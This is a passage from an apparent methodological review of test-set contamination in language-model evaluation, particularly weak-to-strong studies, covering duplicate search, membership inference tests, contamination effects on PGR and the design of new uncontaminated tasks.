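which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The investigator embeds every test item and every passage of the corpus, then keeps the closest passages for each item.

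Spiesberger and colleagues embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. This took two days on eight H100 processors, so the full pretraining corpus would have taken about 200 days on the same machines. Sampling weakens any negative result, because a passage that occurs once in pretraining has a 1% chance of being in the sample, and even one that occurs 100 times has only a 63% chance of appearing there at least once.

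Embeddings also mix topic with content. Two exercises about sorting lists may have similar embeddings but ask for different things, and two problems with the same solution may have dissimilar embeddings because one is about trains and the other about bakeries. In the Olmo 3 data, fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60–85% of pairs above 0.8. The rate rose steeply between those values, but no cutoff separated duplicates from the rest.

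The number of candidates checked matters as much as the cutoff. Spiesberger and colleagues found a duplicate for 28% of CodeForces problems when they checked only the closest passage, and for 76% when they checked the closest 100 passages in each training dataset. For MBPP, the figure rose from 90% to 100%.

### Judging the candidates

In the last step, a language model reads each candidate pair and decides whether the training passage gives away the test item. Spiesberger and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, and had the stronger Gemini 3 Pro review the pairs it accepted. They counted a pair as duplicates if the training passage posed the same task, posed a more general one, or supplied the main insight the test item requires.

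They checked the first judge against 190 pairs they had labeled by hand. It recognized at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task, but missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs and 17% of the MBPP pairs in which the test item was a special case of the training problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. Since it missed more than it wrongly accepted, they describe their figures as lower bounds.

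That reasoning works for the share of pairs that are duplicates, but not for the share of test items that have one. An item counts as contaminated if the judge accepts even one of its 100 or more candidates. If the judge wrongly accepted just 1% of non-duplicates, an item with 100 candidates and no real duplicate would have a 63% chance of counting as contaminated. The review by the stronger model removes some of these errors, and they have much less effect on the figures from the closest passage alone. Those figures are still 90% for MBPP, so its contamination is hardly in doubt, but only 28% for CodeForces, and the 76% depends a good deal on how often the judges were wrong.

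The word "duplicate" also covers different kinds of match. About a quarter of the CodeForces duplicates restated or paraphrased the test problem, while 63% had a different problem statement that the same algorithm solves. One MBPP exercise asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match in the training data asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. The solution to the training problem also solves the exercise, but only for someone who notices that each 0 can count as +1 and each 1 as −1.

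A model that makes this connection has seen the method demonstrated, but it isn't recalling an answer. To learn how much of a weak-to-strong gain comes from recall, an investigator should therefore record each duplicate's form and whether the answer appears with it. Copies and close paraphrases with answers make recall possible. Shared algorithms are evidence of leakage in the broader sense, and a gain on items that share only an algorithm would still be elicitation.

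### What duplicates do to scores

A duplicate in the training data may have had no effect on the model. To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and, as a control, on a related benchmark. The duplicates were exact copies in some runs and rewritten equivalents in others, each with a worked solution. MuSR, the first benchmark in the table, consists of murder mysteries with two suspects. The figures for rewritten items come from the most heavily altered mysteries and from paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles.

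| Benchmark | Accuracy before | After exact copies (copied half / other half) | After rewritten items (rewritten half / other half) | Related benchmark, before and after rewritten items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 87.5% / 87.9% | 28.3% → 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

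On MuSR the gain reached 22 points, and it was as large on the half that had no duplicates, so the model can't have been recalling the solutions to those mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, in which training on some items of a benchmark improves performance on the rest of that benchmark but not on related ones. Their control for MuSR is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, when guessing would give about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement.

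It is also unclear whether duplication caused the MuSR gain. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the worked solutions instead of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy reached only about 82%. Fine-tuning on the corpus passages most similar to the mysteries changed little, but those passages were not mysteries of this kind. The experiments did not include a model fine-tuned on new mysteries that match no test item. Such a model might well have gained as much, since test items with a duplicate in training had no advantage over the others.

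The results on MBPP were different. Training on exact copies of half the exercises raised accuracy by 17 points on that half and 2 points on the other, which looks like recall. Training on rewritten exercises raised accuracy on both halves and added 12 points on HumanEval, another set of Python problems, which looks more like an improvement in programming.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a rate of duplication that they consider realistic. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP exercise. They then built a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples that included four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR mysteries, so one example in twenty was a MuSR mystery. After ten passes through this set, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than they did after the same training without duplicates. The rate is realistic for simple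 coding exercises, but the Olmo 3 data they searched contained no duplicates of MuSR.

These experiments raise a problem for weak-to-strong research. If training on some items of a benchmark improves accuracy on the rest, deleting the leaked items from the test set may not remove the effect of the leak.

### Planting copies at known doses

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination more directly by adding copies of a test to the training data themselves. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems and their worked solutions. Up to 10 copies hardly changed accuracy, about 100 raised it sharply, and the largest numbers of copies brought it to its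 ceiling.

For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the pretraining text, far more than an accidental leak is likely to reach. Small leaks could still do harm in larger models, though. At a given number of copies, the larger models in the experiment benefited more, and nobody yet knows whether the number of copies matters more than their share of the text.

When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to that of an uncontaminated model. They conclude that the gains came from verbatim memorization. That is surely right for these models, but the uncontaminated model solved at most 0.04% of the altered problems, so the models were too weak to learn methods from the copies. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is far larger, kept its accuracy when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems.

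Later training can hide the effect of leaked test data or bring it back. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens of text. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets. Accuracy on the leaked items rose sharply and then fell back, and by the end the contaminated and clean versions scored almost the same.

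They then trained both versions further on the benchmarks' separate training sets, which contained no test items. In nearly every case, the contaminated version regained a lead of 2 to 4 points. After supervised fine-tuning, it led only on the leaked benchmark, but after reinforcement learning it also had a smaller lead on a similar benchmark that had not leaked. In mathematics, this contrast was clearer in larger models.

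The contrast is tentative because the differences are small. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so when two models score between 30% and 70%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is 3.5 to 4 points. That margin doesn't include variation between training runs. But if the effect is real, it matters here because weak-to-strong training is a form of fine-tuning. A strong model could show no sign of contamination when prompted and still recall leaked answers after training on weak labels.

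The effect of fine-tuning can reverse when a model has seen many copies of the test set. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's training set and measured the loss on the test solutions, which is lower when the model assigns the correct text a higher probability. Fine-tuning lowered the loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set and raised it for those that had seen more. They suspect that fine-tuning overwrote memorized solutions and that these small models did not improve enough at mathematics to compensate. Since the strong ceiling comes from fine-tuning on true labels, a heavily contaminated model could have a ceiling that is too low.

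### Test items and test tasks

Training data can also prepare a model for a test without containing any of the test's items. Developers add question-and-answer exercises to pretraining data, or choose the data mixture that produces the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. But it makes comparisons between models misleading, because some models have had much more of this training than others.

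They compared 56 pretrained models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by fitting

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the compute used in pretraining, c is the point on the log scale at which models start to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. The lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

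They corrected for this by giving every model the same practice before testing it. They fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and separately on about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to 0.5 points on both tests. To check the method, they gave this practice to only some of the older models, which created leads of 9 and 22 points. Giving all the older models further practice cut both leads to 0.6 points.

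Memorizing test items could also have produced the newer models' original lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of the questions. On ARC and HellaSwag, a common-sense test, newer models had no significant lead when the score depended on which answer the model rated the most likely continuation. They led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag when the prompt listed the options and asked the model to pick one. A model that had memorized the answers should have had an advantage in both formats. The result explains the average difference between newer and older models. Individual models may still have memorized some items, and both groups may have memorized about equally.

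The same correction would help in a weak-to-strong experiment, where the student isn't trained on true labels. An investigator could first train the strong model on other questions in the same format. If it then matches the usual student before seeing any weak labels, the usual student learned little from those labels beyond what kind of task it was. But this much training may also teach the model the subject, and it doesn't remove any test answers the model has memorized.

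### How contamination distorts PGR

Suppose the supervisor scores 60% on clean items, the student 66% and the ceiling model 80%. PGR is then 6/20, or 0.30. Now suppose 30% of the test items leaked into the strong model's pretraining data, and the student and the ceiling model both score 95% on them while the supervisor stays at 60%. PGR on the whole test doubles to 0.60, although the student does no better on the clean items.

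In general, let q be the leaked share of the test set. Let w, s and c be the accuracies of the supervisor, student and ceiling model on clean items, and w′, s′ and c′ their accuracies on leaked items. Then

measured PGR = [(1 − q)(s − w) + q(s′ − w′)] / [(1 − q)(c − w) + q(c′ − w′)]

In the example, overall PGR is (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 35) / (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 35) = 14.7/24.5 = 0.60. This is the average of PGR on the clean items and PGR on the leaked ones, weighted by each subset's share of the total gap between supervisor and ceiling. The leaked items are 30% of the test set but account for 43% of the gap, and PGR on them is 1.

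So if the ceiling is above the supervisor on both subsets, contamination raises measured PGR when PGR is higher on the leaked items than on the clean ones, and lowers it when PGR is lower on the leaked items. The table uses the clean accuracies and the 30% leak from the example and changes only the scores on leaked items.

| What happens on the leaked items | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Measured PGR |
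|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student and ceiling model both recall the answers | 60% | 95% | 95% | 0.60 |
| Training on true labels overwrites some of the ceiling model's stored answers | 60% | 95% | 85% | 0.68 |
| All three models recall the answers | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.30 |
| Training on weak labels overwrites most of the student's stored answers | 60% | 68% | 95% | 0.27 |
| All three recall the answers, but the student loses some in training | 95% | 90% | 95% | 0.19 |

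Contamination lowers PGR in the last two rows because the student forgets more than the ceiling model does, which is plausible when training is long. If the stored answers are correct, a supervisor that is right 60% of the time contradicts the student's on 40% of the items, while true labels never contradict the ceiling model's. In the example, the student's accuracy on the leaked items would have to fall below 70.5% before contamination lowered PGR. For a method with a clean PGR of 0.90, the threshold is 91.5%, so contamination is more likely to understate the results of a very good method.

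### What to report

An investigator should report PGR, the three accuracies used to compute it, and the number of items separately for the contaminated and clean items. In the original example, PGR would be 1.00 on the contaminated items and 0.30 on the clean ones, so a reader could see that recall had inflated the overall PGR of 0.60.

The comparison is fair only if the two subsets are equally hard, and they often won't be. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates, so a strong model would do better on the contaminated subset even if it had memorized nothing. CodeForces rates each problem's difficulty, so the investigator can pair each contaminated problem with a clean one of the same rating. Without ratings, the best check is to compare accuracy on the two subsets using a model that is about as capable as the student but can't have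 been trained on the items, such as one whose training data are older than the benchmark. The weak supervisor is more convenient to use, but it may have been trained on the same leaked items, and subsets that are equally hard for a weak model may not be equally hard for a strong one.

Duplicates that the search misses stay in the clean subset. Suppose a test set of 1,000 items has 300 leaked ones and the search finds 200. The 800 supposedly clean items then include 100 leaked ones, and PGR on them is 0.44 instead of 0.30. So the report should also give the n-gram length, the share of the corpus searched, the number of candidates per item and the judge's error rates.

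Splitting the test set also makes each figure less precise. With 700 clean items and a student that disagrees with its supervisor on 20% of them, a 6-point gain has a standard error of about 1.7 points. This gives PGR a standard error of 0.08, not counting any uncertainty about the ceiling.

A large difference between matched subsets is good evidence that recall contributed to the gain. A small difference is harder to interpret because of the shallow generalization seen on MuSR. If the leaked items taught the strong model how to handle the whole benchmark, they could inflate PGR equally on both subsets.

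## Testing for exposure without the training data

Without the training data, an investigator can only query the strong model and look for traces of the test items in its behavior. Security researchers call this membership inference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied it as a threat to privacy in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, so learning that someone's record was in the training data would reveal that the person had been in hospital.

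*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as, in effect, a game. A trainer collects a dataset that includes a particular text, then flips a coin to decide whether to delete that text before training. The attacker has the text and can query the trained model, but doesn't know the result of the flip and must say whether the text is a member, meaning that it was in the training data.

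An attacker usually gives each text a score and flags it as a member of the training data if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members flagged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test items leaked. A threshold with a 60% true-positive rate and a 30% false-positive rate flags 30 leaked items and 285 clean ones, so a flagged item is probably clean. A stricter threshold, with rates of 20% and 1%, flags 10 leaked items and about 10 clean ones. Researchers therefore often report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 1% or 5%. They also report the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

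### Scores from token probabilities

The loss test relies on the fact that training makes a model better at predicting the texts it trains on. For a text of n tokens, the loss is

loss(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

and a low value suggests membership. But a simple text has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Min-K% probability deals with this by averaging only over the k% of tokens that the model found least likely. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few surprising words, which training on the text would have made less surprising. Another approach is to subtract the loss of a reference model that hasn't trained on the text, which corrects for how hard the text is to predict.

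The table shows all three scores for two invented five-token texts, with k = 20 so that Min-K% uses only the least likely token. For each score, a lower value suggests membership.

| | Leaked item | Clean item |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each token | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.25 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.02 |
| Loss | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| Min-K% score | 1.61 | 3.91 |
| Reference model's loss | 1.90 | 0.95 |
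| Loss minus reference model's loss | −0.84 | −0.06 |

The loss test picks the wrong item because most of the clean text is easy to predict. The other two pick the right one.

All three need token probabilities, but closed chatbots return only text, as *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) points out. A good reference model is also hard to find, because developers collect much of the same web text.

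### Results on pretraining data

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran these three tests and two others on the Pythia models, which were trained on a public dataset called the Pile. They took the non-members from the Pile's test set, which the models did not train on. In most domains, no test reached an AUC of 0.6. Over the whole Pile, the best AUC on the largest model (12 billion parameters) was 0.56.

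One reason is that developers usually train on each text only about once, among billions or trillions of tokens, so a single text leaves little trace. Duan and colleagues found that AUC rose when models made more passes through their data. The other reason is that non-members usually overlap with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in a non-member Wikipedia article also appeared there.

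Earlier studies had reported AUCs of 0.7 to 0.9, often using WikiMIA, a dataset whose members were Wikipedia passages from before the models' training cutoff and whose non-members were passages about later events. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on only the words in the passages, without querying any language model. It separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.99, mostly by the years they mentioned. On a similar dataset of books it reached 0.94, partly because older editions had "didn't" where newer ones had "did not". A language model's loss could reflect the same differences, so the earlier scores were not evidence of memorization.

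In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) replaced WikiMIA's members with older Wikipedia passages that the models had not trained on. Neither group then contained any members, but Min-K% still separated the two with an AUC of about 0.7. An investigator who compared an old benchmark with newly written questions could likewise mistake a difference in style for exposure.

These failures might only have shown that the tests were weak, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried an attack that needed much more compute. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of web texts, so about half of the reference models had trained on any given text. The attack uses the losses of the models that trained on the text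 and those that did not to estimate what the target model's loss would be in each version of the trainer's game, and compares the target's actual loss with both.

With 128 reference models per attack, the AUC was clearly above chance but stayed below 0.7 for models that had trained once on a dataset of the recommended size. It was just under 0.70 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.55 for one with a billion. Training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC for a small model from 0.62 to 0.74. This attack takes too much compute to run on a frontier model, so its results suggest a limit on how well tests that use less compute can do.

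In *OLMo-Detect*, the best recent evidence, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They matched members and non-members in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality, until a classifier that saw only the words did no better than chance. The best AUC was 0.68, which two tests reached. One of these needs labelled examples. The other does not, and is among the simplest of the 18; it divides the loss by the size of the text after zip compression. Two tests that rely only on the model's written answers to prompts averaged 0.49. Without this matching, AUCs moved by up to 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down.

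The one exception was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, on which the compression test had an AUC of 0.89 with the 7B model and 0.99 with the 32B model. Other kinds of mathematical text were much harder to detect, and the number of copies in the training data did not explain the difference. A membership test can therefore work very well on some benchmarks, but an AUC of 0.99 means only that problems from the training data almost always score higher than similar problems held out of it. If a whole test set has leaked, the investigator has no clean problems from the same source to use in setting a threshold.

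### Why a positive result is not proof

To use such a score as evidence, an investigator has to know how often a model that had not trained on the text would score as high. Zhang and colleagues argue that investigators can't know this for a large commercial model, because they would have to retrain it without the text. Testing the model on newer texts is a poor substitute for retraining because those texts differ in date and subject.

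Comparing a text with unpublished alternatives can also fail as a test of exposure. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites, but not on the books, would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version with the other name, because it would have learned the name from sources written after the book came out.

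A dataset's owner can test whether a model was exposed to the dataset without seeing the model's training data. One method is to add a random string before publishing the dataset and later check how the model ranks that string among all the others that could have been chosen. If there were 1,000 possible strings, the chance of the real one ranking in the top 10 without exposure is at most 1%. The owner can also watermark the text by slightly favoring randomly selected words. Both methods require a benchmark's makers to have planned ahead.

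The third kind, extraction, works on existing benchmarks and needs no token probabilities. If a short prompt makes the model produce a long passage that would be very hard to guess, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of the MATH-500 questions from their opening words. But a model may be unable to reproduce a text it trained on. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Extracting even the easiest of these with 90% probability would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

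### Pooling many items

Weak evidence about single texts can add up over many texts. Suppose members score higher than non-members by a tenth of a standard deviation on average, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53. With 1,000 texts in each group, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 0.045 standard deviations, less than half the true difference. With 100 texts in each group, the standard error is about 0.14, which is larger than the true difference.

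Dataset inference, the method that Maini and colleagues propose, uses this fact. The investigator needs a suspect set and a second set from the same source that the model can't have trained on. The method then has three steps:

1. Compute 52 membership scores for every text in both sets.
2. On half of the texts, fit a linear model that learns which scores best separate the two sets.
3. Apply that model to the other half and test whether the sets' average scores differ.

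With 1,000 texts from each set, this method correctly identified training data in all 20 parts of the Pile, at a significance level of 0.1. It gave no false positives when neither set was in the training data. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues likewise concluded in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that membership inference works on language models only when it combines evidence from multiple documents.

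The second set is hard to obtain. The makers of a public benchmark may have kept back some unpublished questions, but most investigators won't have any. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that even different posts from the same blog differed enough to cause many false positives, and proposed having a language model write the second set. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried that on sets the size of a typical benchmark and got the right answer in only 12 of 32 cases, missing nearly all of the sets that the model had trained on. The synthetic texts were so easy to tell from the real ones that this difference hid any sign of membership. The problem largely went away when the generator had far more text to learn from.

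### Preference for the published order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to test for exposure without a second set. A benchmark is usually a file of questions in an arbitrary order. A model that has never trained on the file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other, but a model that has trained on it may do so because it has learned which question follows which.

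Their test divides the file into blocks of consecutive questions. For each block it computes

s = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

and then checks whether s is above zero on average across the blocks. If the original order really is arbitrary, the investigator can control the false-positive rate, which few other membership tests allow.

Oren and colleagues measured the test's sensitivity by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with known numbers of copies of ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. The test detected every set that appeared 10 or more times, usually with p-values below one in ten billion, but missed all three sets that appeared once. In further runs, detection became reliable at around four copies. They found little evidence of contamination across five public models and eight benchmarks. The clearest exception was Mistral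 7B on a set of science questions, with p = 0.001, a result they regarded as borderline because they had run so many tests.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the test to several multilingual benchmarks and flagged four of them at the 0.001 level in versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. One of the four, XQuAD, asks several questions about each passage. If its file keeps those questions together, even a model that had never trained on it would assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues had excluded 14 of the MMLU files because the order of the questions in them did not seem arbitrary. However, the test did not flag the base version of Gemma, as it presumably would have if the order alone were responsible.

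The order test detects only copies of the file itself. It has no power if the developer shuffled the questions before training, or if the questions appeared one at a time on different web pages. It also misses rewritten versions of the questions (semantic duplicates), which made up most of the contamination in Olmo 3's data.

### After reinforcement learning

Most of these tests assume that the developer trained the model to reproduce the text. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only a correct final answer, so a leaked problem can improve the model's accuracy without making any particular text more likely.

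*From Representation to Readout* (2026) put 64 MATH-500 problems among 640 reinforcement-learning prompts for Qwen2-7B and held out another 64. After training, the model solved 17.0% of the included problems and 8.8% of the held-out ones. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.8 to 15.9 points. Exposure had probably raised the score, but an investigator using tests based on token probabilities would have missed it because it left little trace in those probabilities.

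Reinforcement learning can also hide earlier contamination. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on benchmark problems and then gave them up to 156 steps of reinforcement learning. The AUC of every detection method fell on every benchmark, and the researchers expect longer training to bring it close to chance. They also report that further training does not erase what the models learned from the contaminated data, so scores can stay inflated after the contamination becomes hard to detect.

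Detectors designed for this stage have had mixed results. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced one, Self-Critique, and a benchmark made by adding half the problems from tests such as AIME to a model's reinforcement-learning data. When Shi and colleagues tried Self-Critique on OLMo 2, its AUC was 0.47. Some ordinary likelihood tests did far better on the GSM8K problems from the reinforcement-learning stage, but OLMo 2 had also trained on GSM8K at an earlier stage, and the tests may have detected that instead. A newer method, which Shi and colleagues did not test, appears in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) and looks for similarity in the model's reasoning instead of using token probabilities.

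### Exposure and knowledge

Even a perfect membership test would answer a different question from the one a weak-to-strong study asks. The test determines whether a text was in the training data. The study needs to know whether the student could have recalled the answer. The SciQ question about the least dangerous kind of radioactive decay shows how the two can come apart:

| What the pretraining data contained | Was the test item a member? | Could the student recall the answer? |
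|---|---|---|
| The question and its answer, many times | Yes | Very likely |
| The question and its answer, once | Yes | Perhaps not |
| The question without its answer | Only the question | No |
| The textbook sentence that answers it | No | Quite possibly |
| Only general material on radiation | No | No, but it might work the answer out |

The fourth row matters most because every SciQ question came from a textbook passage. Even if a membership test correctly identified a question as absent from the training data, it would not show whether the model had been trained on the passage.

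*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target" for similar reasons. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often mistake near neighbours of training items for members. That would be an error in a lawsuit, but it would help someone looking for leaked answers, who also wants to catch close restatements. Duan and colleagues found the opposite in language models. When they changed a few words in texts from the training data, the tests confidently classed the altered texts as non-members, often more confidently than they did texts that really were new.

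Scoring the answer instead of the question doesn't solve the problem, because a model that can work out that the answer is alpha decay will also give that answer a high probability. A low loss on the answer could therefore come from memory or from ability, the two things the investigator is trying to tell apart.

### Using the tests in a weak-to-strong study

If the strong model assigns a much higher probability to a benchmark's test questions in their published order than in other orders, or completes them word for word, a weak-to-strong gain on that benchmark may be due to recall, and the investigator should repeat the experiment on other items. The same tests are worth running on the questions that the student trains on.

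Tests that work without the training data can't show that a test set is clean. The model may have seen the items only once, in paraphrased form, or during reinforcement learning, and the tests can miss any of these. Kocyigit and Yildirim's results suggest another risk, since contamination that had almost stopped affecting a model's scores affected them again after fine-tuning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a result that depends on the method and the level of access. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) points out that training two copies of a model, one with the benchmark and one without, measures the effect of the added exposure, but the original model may already have seen the benchmark. Ruling that out would require material that is newer than the original model's training data or provably absent from it.

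Current tests also cannot reliably sort leaked items from clean ones. In the earlier example, 30% of 1,000 items had leaked, and PGR was 0.60 overall but only 0.30 on the clean items. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.68 catches about 27% of the leaked items at a false-positive rate of 10%. It flags 81 leaked items and 70 clean ones. Deleting all 151 lowers PGR only to 0.56, because 219 leaked items remain.

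PGR on the flagged items would be 0.77. Before treating the difference between 0.77 and 0.56 as a sign of recall, the investigator would have to match the two groups for difficulty, because scores based on loss also tend to flag text that the strong model can easily predict.

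## Building tasks the strong model has not met

An investigator can build a new task whose items or rule the strong model can't have met in training, rather than try to show that an old benchmark is clean. If the strong model still beats its supervisor, recall can't explain the gain. The common designs differ in what they rule out.

| Design | What it rules out | What the student may still draw on |
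|---|---|---|
| Items written after the training cutoff | Stored copies of the items | Practice on older items of the same kind |
| Privately written items | Stored copies, while the items stay private | Practice on public items of the same kind |
| Old items with new names and numbers | Stored final answers | Stored solution methods |
| Questions about events that had not yet happened | Stored outcomes | Background knowledge about the people and places involved |
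| An invented rule or language | Stored items and practice with that rule | General skill at finding rules, and any familiar concepts the rule uses |

All of these except the last produce new items of a familiar kind. For example, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that an AI system scored 535.4 at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, where the best human contestant scored 498.27. The system competed live, so it can't have memorized the problems. But its developers had trained it for programming contests, and past contests supply plenty of similar problems. A weak-to-strong gain on new contest problems could likewise come from a skill the student had practised many times, so testing for more than that requires a new rule.

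### Problems newer than the model

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from three programming-contest sites with the date of each contest, so that anyone can test a model on only the problems newer than its training data. GPT-4o did much worse on LeetCode problems released after its cutoff in October 2023, and a DeepSeek model did much worse on those released after August 2023.

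Such a drop might only mean that the later problems were harder. To check this, Zhang and Stadie (*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, 2026) compared each model with newer ones whose training data ran into 2025, since harder problems would have lowered the newer models' scores too. Relative to these models, GPT-4o's score fell 9.0 points at its cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither score fell significantly, by the same comparison, at any other date tested.

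*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) compared GPT-4o's results across programming languages. On problems from after the cutoff, its pass rate fell by 19.2 points in Java, to 32.8%, and by 14.2 points in Scala, to 21.6%. It stayed low and stable in OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data. If the later problems were simply harder, the pass rate should have fallen in all four languages, although it had less room to fall in OCaml and Haskell.

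These results concern old models, and LiveCodeBench is no longer much use for new ones. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the top score, 90.52%, on *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a leaderboard run by the testing company Vals AI, which had stopped running the benchmark on new releases. The problems date from 2023 to 2025, so they all predate the stated cutoff of Anthropic's current models, which is June 2026 according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code. Even across the 66 models in *CurveShift* (2026), many of them older, only about 15% of the model–problem pairs involved a problem newer than the model's release.

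The training cutoff may be uncertain. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot. Other developers give separate dates for pretraining and post-training. The pretraining data for Nemotron 3 Ultra end in September 2025, but its post-training data run to May 2026, so a problem from early 2026 could be in the post-training data even though it is too recent for the pretraining data. Investigators can avoid this uncertainty by using the date the weights were released, since the model cannot have trained on anything written later. This is especially useful in weak-to-strong research, where the student is often a Qwen model.

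But a later starting date leaves fewer problems. With 150 test problems and a student that disagrees with its supervisor on 20% of them, a 6-point gain has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The problems the student trains on should also be new.

### Questions about events that had not yet happened

Forecasting questions exclude recall of the outcome for as long as the outcome doesn't exist. The investigator asks, for example, whether a country will enter a recession by the end of the year, and gets the true label when the year is over. Zhang and Stadie used ForecastBench, a collection of such questions taken from prediction markets. They scored each model by how much smaller its squared error was than the crowd's:

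score = (crowd's forecast − outcome)² − (model's forecast − outcome)²

Five leading models answered questions that were settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by as much as 0.061. An auditor who compared scores over time would have mistaken this for leakage. A more likely explanation is that a model has more information about the months just before its cutoff, and this information becomes outdated over time.

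The absence of a drop in scores on newer problems doesn't rule out leakage. *InteractBench* (2026) found no sudden drop between older and newer programming problems for six recent model configurations, which makes a large leak from any one year less likely. But Zhang and Stadie proved that scores and dates alone can't show how much leakage contributed, however many questions there are. Estimating that also requires a reference, such as a comparable model known to be free of leakage, or a known cutoff at which the score should jump only if the model had memorized outcomes. With such references, they found no significant leakage in five models whose earlier scores had looked suspicious, and a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025.

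Even a small leak can greatly reduce a forecast's error. Suppose a model without the leak would give a 40% chance to an event that then happens. Its squared error is 0.36. If a leaked document moves the forecast only halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09, and the model gets three quarters of the benefit of knowing the outcome. Zhang and Stadie confirmed that small leaks have an effect by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same news-style documents, with the outcomes removed for one copy. A single document that stated the outcome improved the score by about 0.01, and sixteen improved it by about 0.04.

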